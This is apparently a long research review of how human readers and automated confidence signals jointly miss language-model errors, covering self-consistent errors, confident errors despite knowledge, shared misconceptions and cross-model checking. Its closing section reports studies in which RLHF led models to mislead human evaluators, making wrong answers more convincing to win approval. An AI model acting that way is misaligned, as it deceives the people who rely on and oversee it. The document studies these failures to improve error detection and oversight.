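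Help from the model was more clearly harmful this time. When people saw three suggested answers from Sonnet, their majority verdict was right on 20.6% of the questions that Sonnet got wrong, compared with 36.7% without help. The researchers could not show that they had assigned people to the two groups at random, so part of the gap may come from differences between the groups. The result may also differ from the top-2 result because the earlier test used only low-confidence questions, while this one included questions on which the model was confidently wrong.

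### Answering questions instead of checking answers

Neither comparison between unassisted people and a model shows how often people would accept the model's wrong answers, because participants answered the questions without seeing the model's answers. Even on the deception datasets, they judged another assistant's behaviour, not GPT-5-mini's verdict on it.

The 211 shared errors in the nine-dataset study therefore can't all be counted as joint misses. Unlike the neuroscientists' choice between two abstracts, most of these questions allowed people and the model to give different wrong answers, and comparing the answers would expose the difference. Only 21 of the 211 come from the yes-or-no deception datasets, where two wrong answers must match, and Xu and colleagues do not report how often the other wrong answers matched. A joint miss also requires the model's confidence to be high enough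 for a signal to accept the answer, and confidence was often low on the questions that both got wrong.

The participants were not specialists, so experts might correct many more errors on GPQA Diamond and Humanity's Last Exam. The correct answer on GPQA Diamond was always the first option. People chose the first option more often there than on other multiple-choice questions, which may have slightly raised their score. Participants were also allowed to use AI tools, which may have lowered their scores by giving them some of the same wrong answers as the model.

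The study also covers only one AI model, and its test was too small to settle whether the combination helped. The researchers had calculated in advance that they needed 1,500 questions to detect a gain like the one in the fact-checking study, but the final test had 952. For a gain as small as 0.4 points, they estimated a 5.4% chance of a statistically significant result, barely above the 5% expected with no gain. The overlap is better established, with people correctly answering 29% of the questions the model got wrong (95% confidence interval about 24% to 34% for this mixture of questions).

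## Wrong answers that a model repeats every time

Because sampling consistency can't catch self-consistent errors, a person who recognises them would be especially useful. Tan and colleagues tested four kinds of signal, and all four did worse on these errors than on others, with semantic entropy doing no better than guessing. Whether people would catch these errors is still unknown.

### How the researchers selected the errors

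Tan and colleagues used trivia questions from TriviaQA and science questions from SciQ. For each question, they recorded the model's main answer, the one it gives when it always picks the most probable next token, and then sampled 15 more answers with some randomness. They classified a wrong main answer as a self-consistent error if all 15 samples meant the same thing, and as an inconsistent error if even one sample had a different meaning.

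Whether an error counts as self-consistent under this definition depends on the sampling temperature. At a temperature of 1, a model samples answers in proportion to their probabilities, and lower temperatures favour the most probable answer. Suppose a model gives a one-token wrong answer a probability of 80% and the right answer 20%. At a temperature of 1, the chance that 15 samples all repeat the error is 0.8¹⁵, or 3.5%. Tan and colleagues used a temperature of 0.5, which squares the probabilities and rescales them. This raises the error's probability to 0.64/(0.64 + 0.04), or 94%, and the chance of 15 repeats to 40%. A model can therefore make a self-consistent error without giving it a probability near 100%.

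A probe learns from examples, so it might do better on one kind of error just because that kind is more common. To rule this out, the researchers built two test sets for each model and question collection. The wrong answers were all self-consistent in one set and all inconsistent in the other. Both sets had the same number of wrong answers and the same number of correct ones. With four models of 7 to 14 billion parameters, this gave eight comparisons. The table shows the range of AUROC across them.

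| Signal | Self-consistent errors | Inconsistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.36–0.54 | 0.82–0.92 |
| Token probability | 0.46–0.63 | 0.65–0.86 |
| P(True) | 0.53–0.75 | 0.67–0.85 |
| Probe trained on the other question collection | 0.69–0.79 | 0.86–0.92 |
| Probe trained on the same question collection | 0.75–0.86 | 0.86–0.96 |

### Why semantic entropy had to fail

The result for semantic entropy is partly true by definition. If every sample has the same meaning, the entropy is 0, and no correct answer can score lower. Suppose a share q of the correct answers also have an entropy of 0. A self-consistent error ties with those, which counts as half a success, and scores lower than the rest, which counts as a failure. The AUROC is then q/2, which can't exceed 0.5. A few of the measured values are slightly higher, perhaps because the researchers calculated entropy from ten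 samples but selected the errors with 15. The selection also raises semantic entropy's AUROC on the other test set, which includes only errors where the model's answer varied at least once.

In practice, an organisation faces both kinds of error. AUROC compares one wrong answer with one correct answer at a time, so if s is the share of errors that are self-consistent, and the correct answers are the same,

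overall AUROC = s × (AUROC on self-consistent errors) + (1 − s) × (AUROC on inconsistent errors).

For Llama 3.1 8B on the science questions, AUROC was 0.46 for self-consistent errors and 0.88 for other errors. Overall AUROC would be 0.80 if a fifth of the errors were self-consistent and 0.67 if half were. A respectable overall score can therefore hide a group of errors that the signal detects no better than chance.

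Selecting wrong answers that the model repeats every time also makes them harder to detect by token probability, because an answer given 15 times out of 15 usually has a high probability. Token probability may still detect some of them, since the model can split that probability between several wordings of the same answer.

Probes trained and tested on the same collection had an AUROC about 0.10 lower on average for self-consistent errors than for other errors. This drop doesn't follow from the definition of self-consistent errors, which doesn't involve a model's activations, or from unequal training data, since the probes had equal numbers of examples of each kind of error. The activations behind self-consistent errors seem to look more like those behind correct answers. They still carry some information that repetition can't reveal, since the probes did much better than guessing. *The Confidence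 Manifold* (2026) reports a similar gap on questions about common misconceptions, with an AUROC of 0.58 for semantic entropy and 0.77 to 0.92 for probes.

### Larger and newer models

Tan and colleagues also counted both kinds of error in nine models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families, with 1 to 72 billion parameters. Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but the number of self-consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly, so they made up a growing share of the total. By the formula above, semantic entropy becomes less useful as models grow.

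Those models date from 2024, and models that reason at length before answering have since become common. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, tested Qwen3, which can answer with or without such reasoning. This allowed a comparison within the same model. Althoubi drew eight answers to each question and calculated the chance that two wrong answers to it are the same:

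C = Σ nₐ(nₐ − 1) / (n(n − 1)),

where n is the number of wrong answers and nₐ is the number that give wrong answer a. If four of six wrong answers agree and the other two agree with each other, C is (12 + 2)/30, or 0.47.

Reasoning raised the average of C in all ten comparisons, which covered two model sizes and five sets of questions, by a median of 0.13. C also rose on questions where both modes made at least two errors, in all nine comparisons that had enough such questions, so the increase was not just a side effect of reasoning models failing on different questions. But reasoning reduced the share of questions on which fewer than half the answers were right, from 37% to 14% on average. It left fewer errors, and resampling was less likely to expose the ones that remained. These figures don't show whether the number of errors repeated in every sample rose or fell.

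In the smaller Qwen3 model, answers with higher token probability were more likely to be right when reasoning was off, but more likely to be wrong when it was on. An organisation that chose a token-probability threshold with reasoning off could therefore end up trusting the wrong answers after turning it on.

The training that turns a text predictor into an assistant may also make errors more stable. *The Alignment Paradox* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared five models before and after this training on 22,267 factual questions. The researchers counted wrong answers whose tokens had an average probability of at least 95%. Each model made between 38 and 104 such errors before the training and between 560 and 2,061 after it. When the trained models answered each of these questions ten more times, 68.4% of the errors appeared in all ten answers.

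Huang and colleagues attribute most of the increase to the training, but removing the chat format eliminated between 49% and 85% of it in three of the trained models, which suggests that the format matters a great deal. They also report that the AUROC of semantic entropy was 0.78 before training and 0.51 after. The 0.51 may describe only highly confident answers, because those were the errors they resampled. Farquhar and colleagues found a much higher average AUROC with models that included LLaMA 2 Chat, which had similar training.

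Commercial models also repeat wrong answers. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed sets of 50 answers to the expert-level questions of GPQA Diamond. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 gave the same option at least 80% of the time in 77% of the sets, and that option was wrong in 48% of those. In a smaller check with ten answers to each of 48 questions, the error rate at the same level of agreement was 36% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 20% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Some of this agreement reflects the order of the options. When Ding shuffled them, GPT-4.1's most common answer stayed the same in content on only 56% of the questions, so shuffling could expose some errors that resampling misses.

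Models also repeat wrong answers on easier questions. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026), a DeepSeek model gave nine wrong answers to trivia questions, and three further samples all supported the wrong answer in four of those cases. The same happened with two of Claude Sonnet's eight wrong answers. These numbers are too small to show how common such errors are.

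### Certain and wrong despite knowing the answer

A model might repeat a wrong answer because it never learned the right one. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) looked for errors that ignorance can't explain. They kept only questions that a model had answered correctly on all six attempts, then asked those questions again with a different introduction. One introduction described a child who wanted help with a school project, and another described two students taking a hard test that they only needed to pass.

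When a model now gave a wrong answer, the researchers measured its certainty by the probability of the first token, the gap between the two most probable tokens, and semantic entropy. For each measure, they chose the threshold that best separated right answers from wrong ones. Between 10% and 40% of the wrong answers counted as certain. For example, one model had correctly named Scholastic as the publisher of a Harry Potter book. After the child's introduction, it named J.K. Rowling, the author, with a probability of 99% and a semantic entropy of almost zero.

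When a model is certain of a wrong answer after one introduction but answers correctly without it, repeating the question with the same introduction would not expose the error, but asking it plainly might. Some errors made with certainty persist after rewording, though. When a Mistral model answered trivia questions after two different introductions, 36% of the errors it made with certainty after either one occurred after both, compared with 8% for random selections of its errors.

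The true share of errors made with high certainty is probably lower than the published one, because the researchers counted most answers that differed from the reference answer as wrong. Two of the six examples they print are arguably correct. One is "species richness", the standard term for the number of species in an area. The other is Molly Parker as the mother in *Lost in Space*, a part she played in the 2018 remake. Mislabelled answers like these tend to have high certainty because models are usually more confident in correct answers.

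A follow-up, *HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025), sorted errors by whether the model knew the answer and whether it was certain. It also used more ordinary introductions, including simple requests to be accurate. Models still gave wrong answers to 3% to 14% of the questions they knew. When asked to be truthful, Llama 3.1 8B changed its answer for Greenland's national animal from the polar bear to the Arctic fox. Models were certain of 9% to 43% of the errors they made despite knowing the answer.

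To check that the models contained the correct answers, the researchers shifted the models' activations towards the pattern that usually accompanies correct answers. This corrected 13% to 21% of the errors on questions classed as known, but only 5% to 7% of those on questions the models had never answered correctly. The difference supports the distinction between the two kinds of error, although most errors of both kinds remained. Methods based on certainty caught many errors overall but few of the high-certainty errors. Probes did almost as well on high-certainty errors as on the rest, and they also held up better than certainty in Tan and colleagues' tests.

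If models mostly know widely known facts, readers may recognise more of the errors a model makes despite knowing the right answer than of its errors about obscure subjects. Simhi and colleagues did not test this.

### When a definition is missing

A model can also repeat an error because the text it reads lacks information it needs. In *When Local Definitions Are Missing*, Wu and Xiao (2026) studied documents that give familiar words a special meaning. One contract requires a distributor to report unauthorised use of the "Trademarks", which it defines elsewhere as only the names on a list. A model that sees only the reporting clause may wrongly conclude that the distributor must report the use of a similar name that isn't on the list.

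For a controlled test, the researchers invented vocabularies for a trading desk and a restaurant group, and wrote multiple-choice questions that depended on them. Without the definitions, DeepSeek V4 Flash got 229 of 761 questions wrong. For 93 of those 229, it repeated the same wrong answer in ten further samples. The table divides the errors by the kind of word in the question. The AUROC figures come from a subset of 456 questions.

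| Kind of word | Errors repeated in all ten samples | AUROC of disagreement between samples | AUROC of stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar word with a new meaning | 74 of 168 | 0.56 | 0.46 |
| Invented word | 12 of 40 | 0.64 | 0.72 |
| Familiar word with its usual meaning | 7 of 21 | 0.60 | 0.64 |

The signals were least useful for redefined words. Unlike an invented word, a familiar word gives the model no sign that it lacks some information.

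Supplying the definition raised the model's accuracy from 70% to 97%. An explanation that the model wrote from its own knowledge raised it only to 71%, correcting 86 errors but turning 79 correct answers into wrong ones. Short explanations based on the sources also made confidence more informative for Jev, a model that reports its confidence in each answer. The AUROC of its confidence rose from 0.64 to 0.82 on the invented vocabularies and from 0.64 to 0.87 on real contracts. But the explanations also changed which questions Jev got wrong, so the AUROC may have risen partly because the remaining errors were easier to spot.

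Definitions helped less in real contracts, perhaps partly because some definitions refer to other parts of the document. They corrected 163 of the 320 errors made by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra but made 83 correct answers wrong.

Language models drafted most of the questions and answer keys. One of the researchers reviewed 27 questions, most of them chosen because two AI checkers had disagreed about them, and found that 14 were invalid or lacked support in the source. Removing those 14 left the count of repeated errors unchanged at 93 of 229.

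A person who read only the clause about trademarks would, like the model, not see the definition and might accept the same wrong answer. A lawyer would probably recognise the capital letter as a sign that the contract defines the term elsewhere, and look it up. Wu and Xiao did not test either kind of reader.

### Asking a different model

One remedy is to check an answer with a different model. Tan and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B consistently repeated only 9.6% of the self-consistent errors made by Qwen2.5 14B. They used this difference to build a cross-model probe. A second model reads the first model's answer, and a probe trained on the second model's activations scores it. The final score combines both probes:

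score = (1 − λ) × (first model's probe) + λ × (second model's probe),

where the researchers chose the weight λ that worked best on a separate set of questions. This raised the AUROC on self-consistent errors from between 0.75 and 0.86 to between 0.81 and 0.93. Scores on inconsistent errors were still higher, at 0.89 to 0.98.

Their comparison of second models helps to explain the gain. On Qwen2.5 7B's self-consistent errors in science, the model's own probe had an AUROC of 0.825. A small Qwen model and a small Llama model each reached about 0.813 alone. Adding the Qwen model to the probe raised the AUROC to 0.836, and adding the Llama model instead raised it to 0.845. The difference is small, but it fits the combined-sensitivity formula, in which the more helpful of two equally accurate partners is the one whose evidence is less closely related to the first model's.

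However, accuracy mattered more than difference. A 72-billion-parameter Qwen model reached 0.869 alone, and the best weight for the smaller model's own probe was zero. The highest result, 0.879, came from adding Llama 3.1 70B. If the scores follow bell curves and the threshold flags 10% of correct answers, moving from 0.825 to 0.879 would reduce missed self-consistent errors from about 48 to 35 per 100.

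Hamidieh and colleagues use a second method that needs only the models' written answers. They draw two answers from each of five models made by different companies and measure how similar the answers are in meaning. Cross-model disagreement is the similarity among one model's own answers minus their similarity to the other models' answers. If these similarities are 0.95 and 0.40, the disagreement is 0.55.

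Among the 5% of answers on which a model agreed with itself most, where sampling consistency fails, cross-model disagreement was significantly higher for wrong answers than for correct ones. The researchers then added cross-model disagreement to self-disagreement, which in this example is 1 − 0.95, or 0.05. The total is 0.60, or 1 − 0.40. The model's agreement with itself cancels out, so the total measures only how far its answers differ from the other models' answers. On factual questions from SimpleQA, using this total raised AUROC from 0.59 to 0.70 for GPT-4o and from 0.53 to 0.58 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

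The gain was small on questions about common misconceptions. Hamidieh and colleagues attribute such gains to questions with several acceptable answers, but they would also be small if the models had learned the same misconception. In Ding's check of 46 questions, GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were both wrong on 14 and chose the same wrong option on 10 of those, about twice as many as expected by chance. Wu and Xiao found that DeepSeek V4 Flash was wrong on 78% of the questions that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got wrong, compared with the 29% expected if their errors were unrelated.

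These results are compatible with the figure of 9.6% because the two studies counted different things. Tan and colleagues counted only errors that the second model also repeated consistently. Wu and Xiao counted any error on the same question, even if the two models chose different wrong options. A second model's usefulness depends on how often it gives or accepts the same wrong answer, and that rate probably lies between the two figures.

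Whether a second model can correct the first also depends on why the first was wrong. A model trained on other data may know a fact that the first never learned. But if both models read the same clause without the definition it relies on, neither can correct the other, and checking the answer requires the full document.

### How people would judge these errors

None of these experiments measured how often people accept the repeated errors. Their human judges were checking the answer key. No other known study has shown self-consistent errors to people, so it is unknown what share of the wrong answers missed by both people and automated confidence signals are errors of this kind.

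That share could make a large difference. Suppose 40 of 100 wrong answers are self-consistent, and semantic entropy misses all of those and 10 of the other 60. Suppose people also miss 40 of the 100. If people miss both kinds equally often, 20 errors get past both checks. If they miss 60% of the self-consistent errors, and correspondingly fewer of the others, about 27 get past both. If they miss only 20% of the self-consistent errors, about 13 do. People and semantic entropy each miss the same total number of errors in all three cases, but about twice as many get past both in the worst case as in the best.

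Researchers could use the matched test sets to compare how often people accept self-consistent and inconsistent errors. They could mix both kinds of error with correct answers and show people one answer at a time. The correct answers would let researchers check whether people who catch more errors are simply more likely to reject any answer. Some participants should be allowed to search for evidence, while others should only read the answers.

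## Wrong answers that give the reader no reason to doubt

Readers who don't look anything up can judge an answer only by what they already know and how it is written, so those who know little about the subject have only the writing to go on. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) measured readers' confidence and the model's own confidence in the same answers. Readers distinguished right answers from wrong ones only slightly better than chance, and the model's confidence was a much better guide.

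### Readers and models judging the same answers

The study used three models that are now old. GPT-3.5, from OpenAI, and PaLM 2, from Google, answered multiple-choice exam questions on subjects such as physics and world history. GPT-4o mini, also from OpenAI, gave short answers to trivia questions. For the exam questions, the model's confidence was the token probability of the letter it chose, divided by the total for all four letters. For trivia, it was P(True), the probability the model gave to its own answer being true. The researchers picked 350 exam questions for each model and 336 trivia questions, aiming for an even spread from low to high confidence.

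Each model then wrote an explanation of its answer. The readers were 122 people from Prolific, and most of those who saw exam questions had no special knowledge of the subjects. Each person read 40 answers with the models' explanations and estimated the probability that each answer was right. They never saw the model's confidence, and the trivia readers were told not to look anything up.

| Model and questions | Answers that were right | AUROC of the model's confidence | AUROC of readers' confidence |
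|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, exam questions | 55% | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM 2, exam questions | 50% | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o mini, trivia | 63% | 0.78 | 0.59 |

Readers of the exam answers were also too trusting. The average gap between their confidence and the models' accuracy was 26 to 29 percentage points, compared with 10 to 15 for the models' own confidence.

If the evidence follows bell curves, the GPT-3.5 figures correspond to a sensitivity (d′) of about 0.32 for a reader and 0.96 for the model's confidence. If each flagged 20% of correct answers, the reader would miss about 70 of 100 wrong answers and the model's confidence would miss about 45. The paper doesn't report how many wrong answers both would miss. It could be anywhere from 15 to 45, and would be about 32 if the misses were unrelated. The researchers have published the readers' ratings and the models' scores, so anyone could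 count the shared misses.

Even without that count, the combined-sensitivity formula suggests that such a reader adds little. If the reader's evidence were unrelated to the model's, the best combination of the two would raise AUROC from 0.751 to 0.762. At a latent correlation of 0.33, the value that the picture experiment's predictions used for a person and a network, the reader would add nothing. Several readers together might do better, because the published AUROC is an average over individuals.

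### Why the explanations did not help

The researchers gave each model its chosen answer and asked it to explain why. They suggest that once a model has chosen an answer, it writes whatever text best fits that answer, so the explanation sounds assertive even when the answer had a low probability.

A second experiment, with 179 people, varied how long the explanations were and how sure they sounded. Longer explanations made readers more confident but no better at spotting errors. The readers' AUROC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with a single sentence such as "I am not sure that the answer is [A]".

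Readers did respond to expressions of doubt. When the researchers kept only the ratings where the wording matched the model's confidence, readers' AUROC rose to between 0.65 and 0.69. The researchers chose the cut-offs for "not sure" and "sure" using the same ratings, so the gain may be slightly overstated. With GPT-3.5, readers' AUROC was 0.69 at the chosen cut-offs but averaged 0.65 across all those tried.

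Hesitant wording is useful to a reader who has no access to the model's confidence. But a reader who relies on it is using the automated signal second-hand and will tend to miss the same errors, so an organisation that already uses the signal would gain little from adding that reader as a second check.

The exam readers also had to choose an answer after seeing the model's. They agreed with the model 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time and the model was right 39% of the time. People who rated their knowledge of a subject highly were not reliably better at judging the answers.

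### Looking for visible cues in Apple's on-device model

Readers could miss wrong answers because they overlook visible cues or because the answers contain hardly any. Pandey, Pandey and Raghu (2026), in *Confidently Wrong, Silently So*, looked for such cues in answers from a small language model that Apple builds into its devices and lets app developers use. They collected 3,019 short answers in which the model stated a confidence of at least 80 out of 100, and only 858 of these answers were right.

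The researchers trained a classifier to separate right answers from wrong ones using 15 features that a user could see, including length, readability, hedging words, specific details and stated confidence. Its AUROC was 0.55, and a more flexible classifier reached 0.57. The 95% confidence interval for the first figure runs from 0.525 to 0.571, which excludes 0.5, although the researchers call the result statistically indistinguishable from chance. Their test does show that any cue is too weak to be useful by their standard of 0.60. The AUROC was slightly lower for Google's Gemma than for Apple's model, at 0.54, and higher for Llama (0.59) and Ministral (0.64), although the researchers write that the errors of Apple's model are harder to detect than those of all three.

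Some of this result was likely from the start, because answers of a few words can't vary much in style and choosing only confident answers excludes hedged ones. The result therefore applies to short, confident answers and may not hold for longer ones.

Stated confidence didn't help either. On factual questions it averaged 98.8%, and its AUROC was 0.47, so it was marginally higher for wrong answers than for right ones. Some larger models do much better. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) reports Brier scores for models' stated confidence, where lower is better. Claude Opus 4.6 was right 76% of the time and scored 0.103. It would have scored 0.182 (0.76 × 0.24) if it had always stated 76%, so its confidence did help to separate right answers from wrong ones. The older Claude Sonnet 4 scored 0.251, slightly worse than the 0.244 it would have scored by always stating its own accuracy.

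Sampling consistency worked better on Apple's model. Pandey and colleagues drew five answers to each question and measured their agreement, which had an AUROC of 0.75 on trivia and 0.79 on mathematical word problems. These figures came from a separate test in which the model answered freely, so they are not directly comparable with the 0.55. But stated confidence did badly in that test too, with AUROCs of 0.53 and 0.52. Response length, which readers can see, was moderately useful on the mathematical problems, with an AUROC of 0.68, perhaps because the model wrote more when a problem was harder. On trivia, length was no better than guessing.

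No people took part in the audit. The classifier used features such as length and hedging, and could not check whether an answer made sense. A person who knows that Canberra is the capital of Australia will reject "Sydney" however well it is written. The audit therefore shows that these answers have few surface cues, but it does not measure how many errors an informed reader would miss. Pandey and colleagues acknowledge that measuring the harm to users would require a study with people.

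### Questions based on something false

The audit also included 110 questions with a false premise, such as asking about a property of something that doesn't exist. The right response is to decline or point out the mistake. Apple's model did so 31% of the time and otherwise invented an answer with high confidence. The three similar models invented answers to between 7% and 26% of the questions. Apple's model declined fewer than 1% of 150 similar questions that did have answers.

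People who ask a false-premise question in good faith already believe the premise, so they are probably less likely than others to notice that the answer is invented. Sampling consistency can still expose the invention. On a set of 76 false-premise questions, confident inventions fell from 75% to 3% when the researchers withheld every answer on which the five samples disagreed too much.

The cost appears in the results for 103 ordinary factual questions, where the published percentages are precise enough to recover the counts.

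| | Right answers shown | Wrong answers shown | Answers withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show every answer | 44 | 59 | 0 |
| Withhold when samples disagree | 24 | 5 | 74 |

Withholding raised the accuracy of the answers shown from 43% to 83%, but users got an answer to only 28% of their questions. The method withheld 54 wrong answers and about 20 right ones, a false alarm rate of about 45%. A more lenient threshold would show more right answers but also more wrong ones. The method also needs five times as much computation, which drains a phone's battery. The five wrong answers that were still shown are probably errors that the model tends to repeat, and a person would have to question those.

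### False beliefs that people and models share

A person and a model may miss the same error because both have learned the same falsehood. *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) contains 817 questions written to provoke "imitative falsehoods", false statements that a model tends to produce because they are common in its training text. GPT-3 answered that coughing can help stop a heart attack and that cracking your knuckles a lot may give you arthritis.

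The best version of GPT-3 avoided false statements on 58% of the questions. Larger models usually did worse than smaller ones in the same family. In one family, the largest model was 17% less truthful than a model a sixtieth of its size. When the researchers changed a few words to turn the questions into ordinary trivia, larger models did better than smaller ones. Larger models probably did worse on the original questions because they had learned the misconceptions more thoroughly. GPT-3's score was low partly because the researchers had dropped some questions that it consistently answered correctly, but the decline with size also appeared in models that weren't used to choose the questions.

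A person who answered 250 of the questions gave true answers to 94% of them, and so can have shared few of GPT-3's errors. But this was a single participant, who had internet access and a suggested two minutes per question. The score shows that the truth was easy to find, but not that people who only read GPT-3's answer would have doubted it. Lin and colleagues chose questions that they expected some people to get wrong, but did not measure how many people held each false belief or would accept the model's false answers.

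There is better evidence that some automated signals fail on misconceptions. In *The Confidence Manifold*, semantic entropy did little better than guessing on misconception questions from TruthfulQA. On ordinary trivia, *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026) reports AUROCs between 0.75 and 0.88 for semantic entropy with several small models. In *The Alignment Tax* (2026), all ten sampled answers had the same meaning on 40% of the TruthfulQA questions. On those questions, a measure based on token probabilities still had an AUROC of 0.60.

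The probes in *The Confidence Manifold* did much better than semantic entropy, but they judged answers that the benchmark's creators had written, not answers that the models generated. Prewritten answers can contain cues to whether they are true. *Judging by the Cover* (2026) used six surface features to separate TruthfulQA's true answers from its false ones, and reached an AUROC of 0.715 without using the questions. The most useful feature was the number of negations, because the true answer to a question about a misconception often denies something. The probe researchers checked for surface features and concluded that these did not explain their results. Still, a probe trained on one set of questions usually did little better than guessing on another, so its success on TruthfulQA does not show that it would catch misconceptions elsewhere.

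### Current models and old misconceptions

Models have improved much on these questions since 2021. In *New improved multiple choice TruthfulQA*, a January 2025 post, the benchmark's creators estimated that Claude 3.5 Sonnet was probably close to human accuracy at choosing between a true answer and a false one, though they had no human score for this version of the test. They also found that the most capable models now often do best, and they attributed part of the improvement to the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant.

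An older multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA was replaced because it was possible to do well on it without knowing the answers. TurnTrout (2025), in *Gaming TruthfulQA*, showed that a few simple rules could reach 79.6% on that version with the question hidden.

The leading models of 2026 seem to have no published TruthfulQA scores. According to *Judging by the Cover*, the top score on one public leaderboard in May 2026 was 66.9%, from Granite 3.3 8B, but this is a small model, so its score is weak evidence of how the strongest models would do. Developers have had years to train the strongest models on well-known misconceptions, which many web pages also correct. When both people and confidence signals miss a wrong answer from these models, it is probably more likely to involve a false belief that few sources correct, such as a mistaken rule of thumb within a profession, but this is a guess.

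### When the more confident person is usually wrong

Shared beliefs can also undermine the rule of following whoever is more confident, which worked well in the picture experiment. *When Are Two Heads Better than One and Why?* (Koriat, 2012) tested the rule on pairs of people. Participants answered two-choice questions alone and rated their confidence. Koriat then paired them only for the analysis and adjusted the ratings for people who are always more confident than others. For each question, he took the answer of the more confident member of the pair.

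The rule helped on a visual task with randomly chosen images, where it was right 69.9% of the time, compared with 67.8% for the better member of each pair. Koriat then analysed two tasks that deliberately included many items that mislead most people. In one, participants judged which of two lines was longer or which of two shapes was larger, and in the other they answered general-knowledge questions.

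| Items | Better member of the pair | More confident member |
|---|---|---|
| Lines and shapes, most people right | 82.5% | 85.9% |
| Lines and shapes, most people wrong | 26.6% | 19.9% |
| General knowledge, most people right | 80.6% | 85.6% |
| General knowledge, most people wrong | 23.1% | 19.2% |

Accuracy is low in the second and fourth rows because Koriat grouped the items that way, but the grouping does not explain the further drop from following confidence. That drop was statistically significant for lines and shapes, while for general knowledge, with only 13 misleading questions, it could have been due to chance.

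Koriat explains the reversal by assuming that people draw on a shared pool of considerations and are more confident when the ones that come to mind agree. Suppose 70% of the considerations in the pool suggest that Sydney is Australia's capital, and each person thinks of three and follows the majority. About 78% of people will answer "Sydney", and for 44% of them all three considerations will agree. The other 22% will correctly answer "Canberra", but all three will agree for only 12.5% of them. When two people disagree and their confidence differs, the more confident one will be wrong about 84% of the time. Following the more confident person in each pair, and tossing a coin when confidence is equal, lowers accuracy from 22% to 16%.

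The rule can still be useful in general. For lines and shapes, it gained 3.4 percentage points where most people were right and lost 6.7 where most were wrong. At those rates, it would help overall as long as fewer than about a third of the items misled most people. It would help more if someone could recognise the misleading items in advance and follow the less confident person on those. The psychologist Ralph Hertwig raised this as an open question, as the British Psychological Society reported when the study came out.

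Nobody seems to have tested for the same reversal in pairs of one person and one language model. The closest study, *Knowledge-Certainty Diversity Predicts Human-Human and Human-AI Open-Ended Discussion Synergy* (2025), groups questions by one partner's confidence and compares both partners' accuracy at each level, but this measure does not separate the questions that most people get wrong from the rest. Xu and colleagues recorded confidence from both people and GPT-5-mini, so their data could provide a first test.

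Following confidence could help or hurt on questions that involve a popular misconception. If a model has learned the misconception, it may be very confident, and following confidence would then overrule the few people who know the truth but are unsure of it. If the model has learned the correction instead, following confidence would help people most on the questions that usually mislead them.

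## Answers trained to win human approval

People may also miss some wrong answers because developers trained the model to give answers that people approve of. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) first tested this directly with human evaluators in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. After the training, evaluators accepted many more of the models' wrong answers, although the models were hardly more accurate. A probe also failed to detect the errors, but it had not been trained to tell right answers from wrong ones. A later critique found faults in the models' training that probably exaggerated the effect.

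### How rewarding approval changes the errors

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate or compare a model's answers. Developers train a second model, called a reward model, to predict those judgments, then adjust the first model so that its answers score higher with the reward model. If people approve of a wrong answer, the training encourages it just as it would a right one. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyses how bias in people's preferences carries over to the reward model and then makes the trained model agree too readily with its users.

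Rewarding approval could raise the share of wrong answers that people miss in two ways. First, training could remove errors that people notice. Suppose a model gives 100 wrong answers and people accept 40 of them. If training corrects 30 of the 60 they notice and none of the others, 70 wrong answers remain and people still accept 40. The share they miss rises from 40% to 57%, although the number stays the same.

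Training to win human approval can also increase the number of missed errors by making wrong answers more convincing, so that people accept answers they would previously have rejected.

### The experiment

Wen and colleagues used two models with about 7 billion parameters each, Llama 2 for questions about long passages and DeepSeek-Coder for programming problems. They trained each model to imitate human answers, then compared this version with one trained further to earn a reward based on human approval.

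Each passage question had two possible answers, and the model had to choose one and argue for it. The researchers tried two reward models for this task. The task-specific one imitated people's judgments of similar arguments. The general one learned from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two models. The researchers had too few human ratings of programs to train a reward model for programming, so they rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests for its problem. People in a pilot study checked programs in a similar way, writing an average of 2.4 simple tests. The reward had a correlation of 0.59 with evaluators' verdicts, almost as high as the 0.63 between two evaluators.

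The 35 people who evaluated the passage answers were mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, and had three minutes for each answer. The 10 who evaluated the programs were students with programming experience, and had ten minutes and could run the code. Both groups had passed a trial round and earned more for correct verdicts. They didn't know which version of the model had written an answer.

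| Task and reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passages, task-specific reward | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Passages, general reward | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The last column covers only questions that both versions got wrong, so the removal of noticeable errors cannot explain the rise. Each passage question had only one wrong option, so both versions must have chosen the same one. Only their arguments differed, which is good evidence that training made the wrong answers more convincing.

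With the general reward, approval rose by 9.4 points, but *The Policy Cliff* (2025) gives the change in correctness as −1.8 points. These figures show where the extra approval came from. Approval counts every accepted answer, while the error rate counts wrong answers that evaluators accepted and right ones that they rejected. Adding the two gives

approval + error rate = share of answers that are right + 2 × share that are wrong and accepted.

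Approval rose by 9.4 points and the evaluators' error rate by 7.4, while the share of right answers fell by 1.8. The share of answers that were wrong and accepted therefore rose by (9.4 + 7.4 + 1.8) / 2 = 9.3 points, so almost all of the extra approval went to wrong answers.

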